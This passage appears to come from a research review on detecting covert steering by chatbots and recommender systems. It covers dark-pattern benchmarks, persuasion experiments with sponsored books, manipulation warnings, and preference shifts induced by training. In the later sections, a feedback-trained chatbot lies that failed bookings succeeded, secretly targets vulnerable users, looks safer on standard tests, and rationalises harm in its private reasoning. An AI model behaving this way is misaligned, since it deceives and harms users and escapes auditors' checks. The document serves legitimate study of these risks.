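Developers release models too often to run a large human experiment on each one. Many tests therefore use a benchmark, a standard set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, built one for dark patterns, which are design or conversational tactics that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make. It has 660 prompts in six categories:

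- Brand bias: favouring the developer's own products.
- User retention: fostering a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is.
- Sycophancy: reinforcing the user's views at the expense of honesty.
- Anthropomorphisation: presenting itself as a person or as something other than a chatbot.
- Harmful generation: producing harmful content.
- Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it.

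The researchers wrote example prompts by hand, used language models to generate more, and reviewed the results. Each of 14 models then replied once to each prompt, and three of those models labelled all the replies. On average, 48 per cent of replies were labelled as showing a dark pattern. Sneaking was the most common, at 79 per cent, and sycophancy the least, at 13 per cent. Averages for individual models ranged from 30 to 61 per cent. Newer versions have since replaced all 14 models, so the ranking does not apply to current ones.

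The researchers designed the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the 48 per cent does not estimate how often users meet them. The score is more useful for comparing models on the same prompts, or for checking whether a new version of a model is worse than the last. Even then, an overall average can mislead. Mixtral 8x7B showed brand bias in only 8 per cent of cases, which would matter to a company choosing a shopping assistant, but it presented itself as human-like in 76 per cent, which would matter to a company choosing a companion for lonely people.

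Only some of the categories resemble covert steering. Brand bias can covertly steer a user towards the developer's product. Sneaking can change what a reader believes a document says. Harmful generation mostly tests whether a model will comply with a bad request, and a user who asks for a misleading story knows that it is misleading.

The labels may also favour some developers. Kran and colleagues used three models as labellers because a model might be lenient towards its own family. They found a possible case of this, in which Gemini rated brand bias in Gemini models as less deceptive than the other two labellers did.

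DarkBench measures only how often a model's replies are manipulative, not whether they change what people do. It scores a single reply to each prompt, so a model could do well and still steer people over many turns by mentioning one option slightly more often than the others.

### Simulated users

Some newer benchmarks replace the single prompt with a conversation in which a second language model plays the user. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way in 48,540 conversations. It combined material from 26 benchmarks into 809 criteria, each describing a behaviour that a model should show or avoid.

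For each criterion, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user for up to six turns. It had a character, a reason for seeking help and private instructions to draw out a failure, for example by demanding a direct answer at the third turn. GPT-5.6 Luna judged from the finished conversation whether the behaviour had occurred.

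In ImpactBench, the models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 per cent of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1 per cent. The benchmark has no category for manipulation. Its closest measures concern people's control over their own decisions and their emotional dependence on a chatbot. Models avoided the undesirable behaviours in 45.8 per cent of conversations on the criteria adapted from HumanAgencyBench, an earlier test of whether assistants support users' agency, and in 35 per cent on the criteria for emotional dependence. One of the lowest scores, 1.7 per cent (one conversation in 60), was for avoiding messages that invite the user to keep talking or come back. That criterion may count polite offers of further help as well as pleas not to leave.

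Testing a model over several turns can reveal behaviour that a single reply would not. In one case, a simulated user was torn between a stable job and an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a balanced way to compare them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." After the user challenged it again, it admitted that it had sounded too certain and returned to the trade-offs. A test that looked only at its first or last reply would have missed the lapse. The case is not covert steering, because the user asked for a verdict and could see it, and nothing suggests that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

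Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had their own experts rate a sample of simulated users, and the experts found 81 per cent somewhat or very realistic. The majority view of a panel of outside experts matched the judge's in 83.3 per cent of the cases the panel reviewed. The outside experts agreed with each other much less on some criteria, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.12 and 0.54 on the four where several people had rated the same conversations. As with the eight tactics, part of the uncertainty comes from the concepts, so a better judge would not remove it.

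The choice of judge is another weakness. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models under test. It and GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same developer, had the two highest overall scores on both desirable and undesirable behaviour. Those scores may be accurate, but a second judge from another developer would make the ranking more convincing.

Simulated users let researchers put every model in the same situation and test behaviour that would be unethical to try on people. But the simulation can change the measurement. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants, the judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5 per cent of replies when the model was told to use them and 22.3 per cent when it was given only the goal, more than twice the rates with real people. They think the simulated participants probably behaved differently from real ones. They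 could also prompt the model more aggressively when no person was exposed to it, which may account for some of the gap. In the neutral chats, which real participants never had, the rate was 1.9 per cent.

Simulated users can't provide the measure of efficacy that benchmarks lack. A simulated user's statement that it has changed its mind is a language model's prediction of what a person would say, and someone has to check that prediction against real people. Dezfouli and colleagues checked this for the game with the squares and found that their adversary steered real players somewhat less than simulated ones. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked experts whether their simulated users seemed realistic, which is an easier test to pass than predicting what real users would do.

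## Do people notice steering, and do warnings help?

To tell whether steering is covert, researchers also have to measure what people noticed. Some let participants flag suspicious messages during the task. Others ask afterwards what the system's goal was, whether it was trying to influence them, or which option it was pushing. The answers depend heavily on the method. In two experiments where a chatbot promoted books, 61 per cent of participants said they had noticed in one and 22 per cent in the other.

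### Two experiments with books

The higher figure comes from *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 528 people in the UK chatted for ten minutes with a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, then said which they would buy. The assistant had instructions to favour *Norwegian Wood* with some participants and *Kafka on the Shore* with the rest, subtly and without lying. The researchers estimate that switching the favoured novel would have changed the choice of about 36 per cent of people.

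*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a setting closer to a real shop. Its 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the US, each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five language models. Of the books it displayed, the software randomly marked a fifth as sponsored. Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

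| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Accuracy of those who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | about 12% | 24.4% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | about 10% | 37.6% |
| Chat told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | at least 35% | not given |
| Chat told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

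The last column shows what share of the books these people named were really sponsored. The figures marked "about" or "at least" are calculated from Salvi and colleagues' published combined score, in which anyone who reported no bias counts as zero.

The two experiments differed in ways that could explain much of the gap between 61 and 22 per cent. Werner and colleagues told participants beforehand that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell certain books. They also paid £2 for correct answers about the steering, and participants chose between only two books, which makes steering easier to spot. The share of people who notice steering therefore depends on the set-up and is weak evidence of how observant people are in general.

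### How each question can mislead

Asking people directly whether a system is biased can make them suspicious. Neither experiment tested for this, but the first two rows of the table suggest that some people say yes with little evidence. About one in ten reported bias when the system had only put sponsored books first. People in the search group who tried to name the favoured books did little better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

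To measure false alarms properly, researchers need a group who talked to an assistant that favoured no option. Werner and colleagues left this group out, reasoning that its choices would fall between those of the two steered groups. That is a fair argument for a study of choices, but a study of awareness also needs to know how many people would have accused a neutral assistant of steering them.

People are less likely to identify the target correctly by luck. Of those who told Werner and colleagues that they had noticed steering, 96.3 per cent also named the right book. Guessers would be right half the time, so only about 7 per cent of this group can have been guessing. But the rest may not have known which book was favoured when they made their choice. The assistant mentioned that book about 1.7 times as often as the other, so participants could have worked out the answer when asked, by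 recalling which title came up more.

A "no" answer can also be misleading. In the study in the fourth row of the table, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a label on each of them. Many still reported no bias or named the wrong books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Or participants may have known that the chatbot was promoting products but not called it bias, because the shop had been open about it.

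Open questions avoid suggesting an answer, but the replies can be ambiguous. Someone who says "it was helping me pick a book" may have noticed nothing, or may have noticed the push and not thought it worth mentioning. Flags record a reaction during the conversation, but people have to interrupt what they are doing and need to know what to flag.

### Steered without noticing, and steered anyway

Despite these problems, the figures from Salvi and colleagues show that some people were steered without reporting it. Compared with the chat that only put sponsored books first, the persuading chat moved at least 34 in every 100 people to a sponsored book, but only 22 in 100 reported bias. Even if all 22 were among the people moved, at least 12 others were moved and did not report bias.

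For the chat that hid its intent, the same calculation doesn't prove that anyone was steered without noticing. The chat changed the choices of about 14 people in 100, and almost 15 in 100 reported bias, so everyone it steered could be among those who reported bias. That is unlikely, but ruling it out would require a breakdown of choices by whether people reported bias.

Among participants who told Werner and colleagues that they had noticed the steering, its direction still had a clear effect on which book they chose (p < 0.001). The effect seemed larger among those who had not noticed, though the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.09).

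That difference doesn't measure how much noticing protects people. Someone who leaned towards *Kafka* and kept hearing about *Norwegian Wood* had more reason both to notice the push and to resist it than someone who already agreed with the assistant. To measure the effect of awareness, researchers have to create it themselves, for instance by warning a randomly chosen half of the participants.

Salvi and colleagues told all participants at the end which books were sponsored. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they chose once before this disclosure and once after. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book at first, with no significant differences between the conditions. After the disclosure, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, and by 1.2 points in the search group.

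The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced people. But about two-thirds of people accepted a dollar to give up a book that cost $7.40 on average, whichever system they had used. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect weak preferences, but it doesn't show how well people would resist steering on something they cared about.

### Why following advice is not evidence of manipulation

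A much larger trial by Luettgau and colleagues, with 6,474 participants, appears to show even greater influence. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 79 per cent of people followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation, and more than 60 per cent followed high-stakes recommendations. The trial's title gives both main findings: *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-Being*.

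We cannot tell from a compliance rate of 79 per cent how many people were covertly steered. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with a persistent cough to see a doctor, and he goes. He may have been planning to go anyway, or the chatbot may have persuaded him with a good reason that he could check. He would also count as complying if the chatbot had steered him towards a hidden target.

The book experiments include comparisons that a compliance rate alone lacks. Werner and colleagues had the same assistant push in opposite directions, so the difference in choices reflects the push. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the rest. Participants chose sponsored books 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance, and the obvious explanation is that the chatbot persuaded them.

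### A watchdog for chatbots

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether warnings help. They had 150 people in the US plan a week in Paris with a chatbot and then research a work presentation on social media. GPT-4o wrote the chatbot's 28 replies. At ten fixed points, the researchers instructed it to use one of five dark patterns from DarkBench.

For sycophancy, the chatbot was instructed to praise the user's taste and then make a suggestion. For brand bias, it was instructed to describe one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and its rival in one plain sentence. The favoured hotel had lower Google ratings and a higher price, which participants could check through links for both hotels. After every dark pattern, participants either chose between named options or accepted or declined the chatbot's suggestion. Going along with the chatbot counted as compliance.

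GPT-4o wrote the replies live, so it might not have followed the script. To check, the two lead authors read 150 random replies without knowing which ones the script had marked. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 marked replies, and they agreed on 40 of these. Each found one in only 2 of the 99 neutral replies. The manipulation therefore usually appeared where the script called for it, though coders from outside the team would have been a stronger check. The blunt instructions also probably made the patterns easier to recognise than they would be in ordinary use.

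The defence used a cartoon dog beside the chat and a second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, that checked each exchange for the five patterns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had picked this model from nine candidates because it agreed with the script on 92 per cent of replies in a trial run. In the experiment, agreement dropped to about 80 per cent. The model caught about 87 per cent of the scripted patterns but also flagged about a quarter of the neutral replies.

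The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five conditions. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns before they started, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. For the last two groups, whenever the classifier detected a pattern, the dog barked, named the pattern and asked a question about the exchange. One group could dismiss this warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

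| Condition | Compliance | Dark patterns flagged (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warning, dismissable | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warning, written reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly compared with no help (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). The clearest change was in the choice of hotel, where half of the people without help picked the worse, more expensive one, compared with 13 per cent of those who saw dismissable warnings.

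With 30 people in each group, the measured drop in compliance was 18 points, but the true drop could plausibly be anything from about 8 to 28. The briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, so the data don't show that the briefings failed. The two groups with the barking dog did not differ significantly, so the data also don't show that having to write a reply weakens a warning.

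### Fewer bad choices without more flags

Participants could flag any reply they thought contained a dark pattern. The median flagging rate was 0 per cent in every group, and 120 of the 150 participants flagged none of the ten replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation may be separate from resisting it.

That may be right, but the flags are weak evidence for it. A participant who has just seen the dog bark and name the pattern has little reason to report it again, and even less if she has also typed a reply about it. That could explain why the group with compulsory replies flagged the least. The two groups that flagged the most had read definitions of the patterns beforehand, so some of the others may not have known what to look for.

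The researchers also asked everyone at the end how present dark patterns had been, on a scale from 1 (very absent) to 7 (very present). People with dismissable warnings gave an average rating of 3.12 and people with no help gave 3.51, a difference that was not significant. This is odd, since the first group had seen about 13 warnings over 28 replies. Perhaps they disbelieved the warnings, about a third of which were false according to the script, or perhaps they thought "dark pattern" was too strong a term for a compliment.

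The results for individual patterns need the same caution as those from the advice trial. Across all groups, people flagged sycophancy 4.0 per cent of the time and complied 77.0 per cent of the time. The flattering reply came with a travel or research suggestion that many people would presumably have accepted without the compliment, so the compliance rate doesn't show how often flattery worked. Participants also made choices after neutral replies, and the acceptance rate there would be a natural comparison.

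Claims by the chatbot to have human memories or feelings drew the most flags, at 14.0 per cent, but compliance was still 73.3 per cent. Brand bias had the lowest compliance, at 29.3 per cent, possibly because participants could compare two named options side by side.

### Telling people what the chatbot wants

Smith and colleagues built a more detailed warning system, called DISARM, and tested it on 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought eight statements were, and chose a topic on which they had low belief and low confidence. The chatbot, built on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden aim connected to that topic, such as nudging someone towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. After seven to ten messages, participants rated the statement again.

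About half of them had DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed whether it applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When the reader clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained how it might work on the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far.

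Interviews with 12 people had shaped this design. The interviewees rarely used a permanent side panel that listed every tactic, and several found it overwhelming. Most wanted one warning they could not miss and the rest available on request.

Beliefs moved 15.30 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.30 points with it. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). People in both groups became about 11 points more confident in their view, so the warnings did not leave them unsure what to think.

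The evidence on awareness is indirect. Smith and colleagues asked participants an open question about what they thought the chatbot had been trying to achieve, but used the answers only for exploration. On scales from 1 to 7, people with DISARM rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30) and trusted the chatbot's good intentions less (3.51 against 5.02). Their intention to act on the advice fell by less, from 4.24 to 3.23.

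Most people who received the warnings did not confront the chatbot. They went along with it in 40.5 per cent of their messages, disputed its claims in 28.4 per cent, and questioned or criticised its motives in 4.6 per cent.

### Why the warnings worked better than the labels

Both warning systems reduced the chatbot's influence, one on choices and the other on beliefs. DISARM also made people more suspicious, raising their ratings of bias by 1.25 points. With the barking dog, ratings of dark patterns did not rise, and the data are consistent with an increase of at most about a third of a point. The two questions were worded differently, but DISARM also gave people much more information, since it told them what the chatbot's goal might be.

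DISARM could do this because Smith and colleagues gave it access to the chatbot's private plan, which named the tactic and aim before each reply. They had first tried to infer the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, a measure on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.35 and 0.49). A language model barely agreed with them (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11). The 12-point effect therefore shows what an accurate warning can do, while the barking dog better indicates what warnings based on text alone achieve at present.

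The "Sponsored" labels tested by Salvi and colleagues did much less. With the labels, 55.5 per cent of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 12 percentage points, and the two groups took part a few weeks apart. The labels showed which books were sponsored but not how the chatbot was arguing for them. Participants also had little reason to avoid a sponsored book, because it was as likely to suit them as any other. By contrast, the favoured hotel in Paris was a worse deal, and DISARM revealed an aim that was bad for the user.

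Neither team tested its warnings on a chatbot that gave honest advice. A warning that made people reject everything would also lower compliance and belief change. The dog barked at many harmless replies, and the published results don't show whether people then turned down good suggestions. Some participants may also have resisted because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. The hotel choice is the best evidence that the warnings did more than make people reject everything, because people who had warnings more often chose the option that was better on both price and ratings.

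A warning system also steers people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call theirs "a second layer of persuasion" and argue that someone independent should audit it. A company could use a similar system to warn people about recommendations for its competitors.

### What complaints and classifiers miss

A regulator who waits for complaints will hear about few cases. When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6 per cent of shoppers reported bias when asked directly, and presumably fewer would have complained unprompted. The number of complaints is also hard to interpret. Compared with the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, the one that hid its intent led about 14 more shoppers in 100 to choose those books, but only about 5 more in 100 to report bias. Compared with the search page, about 3 more in 100 reported bias.

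The content of complaints is more useful than their number. People who reported bias identified the product correctly far more often when the chatbot was persuading them than when it was not. If many users independently name the same product, an investigator has a lead, though some users will name a popular product anyway.

Classifiers that read conversations do not depend on users noticing anything, but they raise false alarms. In the dog experiment, more than a third of the chatbot's replies followed a manipulative script. If only 5 per cent of replies in ordinary use were manipulative and the classifier performed as it did in the experiment, about one alarm in six would be correct, and people might soon learn to ignore the alarms.

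A better classifier would remove some of these errors, but much steering is visible only across several replies. Salvi and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. This is only an association, because the researchers did not control when the chatbot used each tactic. The chatbot also wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another, or 29 more when told to hide its intent. A program can measure this imbalance by comparing descriptions across a conversation, but one that checks each reply for flattery or threats may miss it.

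Steering by omission is even harder to detect from the text. Suppose a traveller asks for hotels near a station, and the assistant fairly describes three good ones but leaves out the cheapest because it pays no commission. Every sentence is accurate, and only someone with the full list of hotels could see the steering. Timing is hard to detect for a similar reason. An assistant that mentions a discount only to customers who hesitate uses the same true sentence as one that mentions it at random, just as every smiley face in the game with the squares marked a real reward. To detect the pattern, an auditor has to compare many conversations and check what the customer had just done each time the offer appeared.

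## Can training for engagement or approval produce steering that nobody asked for?

In most of the chatbot experiments described so far, researchers wrote a hidden goal into the chatbot's instructions. A commercial system may have no such goal. Its developers may only want to satisfy users, and may reward the system for clicks, return visits or thumbs-up ratings. But a system can raise these scores either by serving people's existing tastes better or by changing what they want. A change in what a user wants is called an induced preference shift if the system's own outputs caused it.

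### When changing the user pays

Suppose a video app shows a user one of two items in each of 20 rounds, and the app's reward is the user's chance of clicking. Item A always gives a reward of 0.6. Item B gives 0.4 at first, but the user grows fonder of it each time it appears, which raises its next reward by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.9.

A one-step optimiser compares only the immediate rewards, so it shows A every time and earns 12. A long-horizon optimiser maximises the total over all 20 rounds, so it shows B every time. The first ten rounds earn 0.40, 0.45 and so on up to 0.85, which comes to 6.25. The other ten earn 0.9 each, bringing the total to 15.25.

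| Rounds counted | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 12.00 | 15.25 |

Showing B lowers the app's total by 0.5 over the first four rounds and raises it overall only if the optimiser counts at least ten rounds. By the end, the user's chance of clicking B has risen from 40 to 90 per cent. Nothing in the program refers to changing anyone, because the user's growing taste for B is just one of the things that affect the total.

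A one-step optimiser can change the user too, by accident. If it shows B five times while trying options at random, B's next reward is 0.65, and the optimiser will prefer B from then on.

A short horizon can create an incentive that a longer one would remove. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which wins a click today but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system has a reason to avoid clickbait only if it counts those later losses. The paper reports that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

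### A news feed with changing readers

The training method can matter as much as the reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "hidden" if changing the users would raise a system's score but its training gives it no way to learn this. The paper asks whether a developer could reveal such an incentive to the system by changing the training method but not the score.

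Researchers began with a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point now but adds a whole point to its next round. They trained the program on immediate rewards only, so it should have learned never to cooperate. Regular cooperation would show that the delayed benefit had influenced training when it was not supposed to.

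With ordinary training, the program almost never cooperated. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and periodically replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so they were copied more often, even though each still learned only from immediate rewards. In large populations, cooperation became common.

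Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. In each round, a reader arrived, the recommender chose the top article, and the reader clicked on something. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks. Seeing a topic at the top always increased that type of reader's interest in it. Readers' interest in the top article also affected how likely they were to return.

The researchers measured the change in interests with the cosine distance, where w lists a reader type's interest in each topic:

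distance = 1 − (w(start) · w(now)) / (|w(start)| × |w(now)|)

If someone's interest in two topics goes from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.22. If the balance stays the same, the distance is 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measured changes in the mix of readers. It is 0 when the current mix matches the original and grows as the two diverge.

Across 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and typically only one type was left after a few hundred rounds. Population-based training produced more change only among recommenders that predicted over 60 per cent of clicks correctly. Below that, it produced less, which suggests a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit the incentive.

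Krueger and colleagues stress that readers in this simulation change because they were programmed to. The simulation shows that a training method can speed up the change, but not that real readers are so easily moved. It also separates changes in readers' views from changes in who uses a site, which look alike in a platform's averages. If moderate readers leave, the average reader becomes more extreme even though the site hasn't changed anyone's mind.

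The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. If a learner changes its users, the next learner gets the benefit. Context swapping nearly eliminated cooperation in the small game but did not work well on the news site.

### Measuring an induced preference shift

Krueger and colleagues compared each reader only with that reader's starting point. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) added a second baseline and a measure of how much a shift matters.

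In their simulation, each user's preference is a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Each item also has a direction, and engagement is highest when the two match. Users see a selection of items, usually pick one close to their preference, and then drift towards preferences that the recommender seems likely to satisfy. The researchers made users choose more predictably when their preferences lie in certain parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

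The measure of shift adds up this difference over all rounds:

D = sum of (x · u − x · s)

Here x is the item the user picked, u is the preference the user developed with the recommender, and s is the preference the same user would have had under the baseline. If an item matches u exactly and s is 60 degrees away, x · u is 1, x · s is 0.5, and the round adds 0.5 to D. A large D means users enjoy things they would not otherwise have cared for.

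One baseline keeps each user's starting preferences fixed, and the other uses the preferences users develop when a recommender picks items at random. The table shows how much engagement the chosen items produced, as measured by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
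| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the one-step version, but its items had no value when judged by users' starting preferences. Its D was 7.57 against the first baseline and 8.58 against the second, roughly twice the one-step recommender's figures. The one-step recommender also shifted users' preferences, as in the example with items A and B.

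The researchers trained the "penalised" recommenders to maximise the sum of all three columns, so that moving users away from the baselines no longer increased their reward. With a long horizon, this kept preferences much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30 per cent lower (5.28 against 7.49), which a company would hardly overlook. The researchers also judged success by the same sum. A higher sum shows that the training worked, but whether users are better off depends on whether these are the right baselines.

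On a real platform, nobody can observe preferences directly. The researchers therefore fitted a model to records of what users had seen and picked, and used it both to train new recommenders and to estimate the preference shifts they would cause. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst one. An unpenalised long-horizon recommender trained this way had an estimated sum of 7.17, more than double its true value of 3.36. The model also relied on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which an auditor of a real platform could easily get wrong.

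### Shifted compared with what?

One objection is that preferences have no neutral baseline. Even random recommendations can change what people like. If half the catalogue is celebrity gossip, about half of a random feed will be too, and some users will acquire a taste for it. In the simulation, users who saw random items also drifted away from their starting preferences, in the opposite direction from users with the other recommenders. Starting preferences aren't a neutral baseline either, because measuring against them makes all learning look suspicious.

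Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see and digest all the available content and choose freely among it. Because no such people exist, in 2022 they instead treated the two baselines as "safe" shifts, meaning changes they were fairly willing to trust, and flagged anything far from them for further investigation. They used two baselines because neither is right on its own, and they accepted that this method would raise false alarms about harmless recommenders.

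Their 2024 paper treats the problem as one that more data alone would not solve. It defines influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would develop if the system did nothing, so the definition covers good teaching as well as manipulation.

The paper's main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. His first exposure subtracts 100 points from the system's total, and each later one adds 100, so converting Bob produces a net gain from the third exposure onward. Bob before the conversion and Bob after it disagree about whether the system served him well. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers could make the change seem welcome.

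They examine eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find flaws in all of them. Using only the initial preferences can trap people in views they would have outgrown. Using the final ones lets the system create preferences that are easy to satisfy. A rule that allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to inaction is safe, but in Bob's case it allows no action at all. They suspect that no perfect rule exists, but note that people help each other acceptably without one.

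The objection matters more for choosing what a system should aim for than for detecting steering. In the simulation, the long-horizon recommender moved users much further than the one-step version did, measured against either baseline. An auditor can therefore say which of the two changes people more without deciding which preferences are authentic. If the baselines had given opposite rankings, the auditor would have to report both. Researchers running a field experiment on a real feed face the same choice of baseline.

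### Flattering the few who reward it

Chatbots can learn to exploit users without such a long horizon. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already gone through safety training, as a chatbot in repeated rounds. Each round used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations, given by other language models playing the users.

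The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In one, users said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rewarded encouragement. In another, users asked for political opinions and rewarded agreement. In a third, users were unsure whether to try something risky, and if they went ahead, they enjoyed it and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. In the last, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but its booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure.

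The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea anyway. It also left out the dangers of risky activities, and simulated users took them up much more often. The case of risky activities is the closest to the example with items A and B, because the chatbot first changes what the user does and then gets higher ratings. The researchers call the set-up for this case unrealistic, since people who take a harmful step often regret it.

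Real users might not all reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the first kind of conversation with a population in which only some users approved of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent did, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The details often implied that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared when they did not.

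A chatbot that steers only a small group of vulnerable users is hard to catch by sampling conversations. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users. A better test repeats the same conversation and changes only the details about the user. When Williams and colleagues did this, the trained model gave sound advice to one version of the user and harmful encouragement to the other.

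Their attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results:

- **Adding safety data.** The researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into each round, up to 75 per cent of the training data. This hardly reduced the harm, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering conversations.** A second language model removed conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them, which the filter was worse at catching. In other tasks, it learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

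The researchers also asked a trained model to reason privately before replying. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as for the user's own good. An auditor who searched such reasoning for a stated plan to exploit people would usually find none, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

These experiments show that training on approval can select for deception without anyone asking for it, provided that some users reward it. The users were simulated, so the experiments provide no evidence of an effect on human behaviour. When Williams and colleagues tried longer horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. The experiments therefore did not show the slow cultivation of a user's tastes, which is the main worry about recommenders.

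### Do real people reward flattery?

Developers have long trained chatbots on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer replies that tell them they are right, the chatbot can learn to write such replies.

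The preference for validating replies appears weaker than that account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a study of three large collections of people's comparisons of replies. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the gap varied between collections. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

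A reward model's weak preference can have a large effect after training. Suppose half of a chatbot's draft replies agree with the user, and the reward model gives these a tiny bonus but otherwise scores all drafts alike. If training keeps the highest-scoring of four drafts, it keeps one that agrees unless all four disagree, which happens one time in 16. The share of agreeing replies rises from 50 to 94 per cent, however small the bonus. Real drafts also differ in quality, which would weaken the effect.

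*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of this amplification and proposes a remedy. The remedy is a rule that training must not increase agreement with the user's stance. Among the models that satisfy this rule, the method selects the one closest to what normal training would have produced. But if people mostly reward agreement when it is deserved, a blanket rule could also block improvements.

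The effect of training on sycophancy can depend on what a model is trained for. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which training for human preferences increased sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

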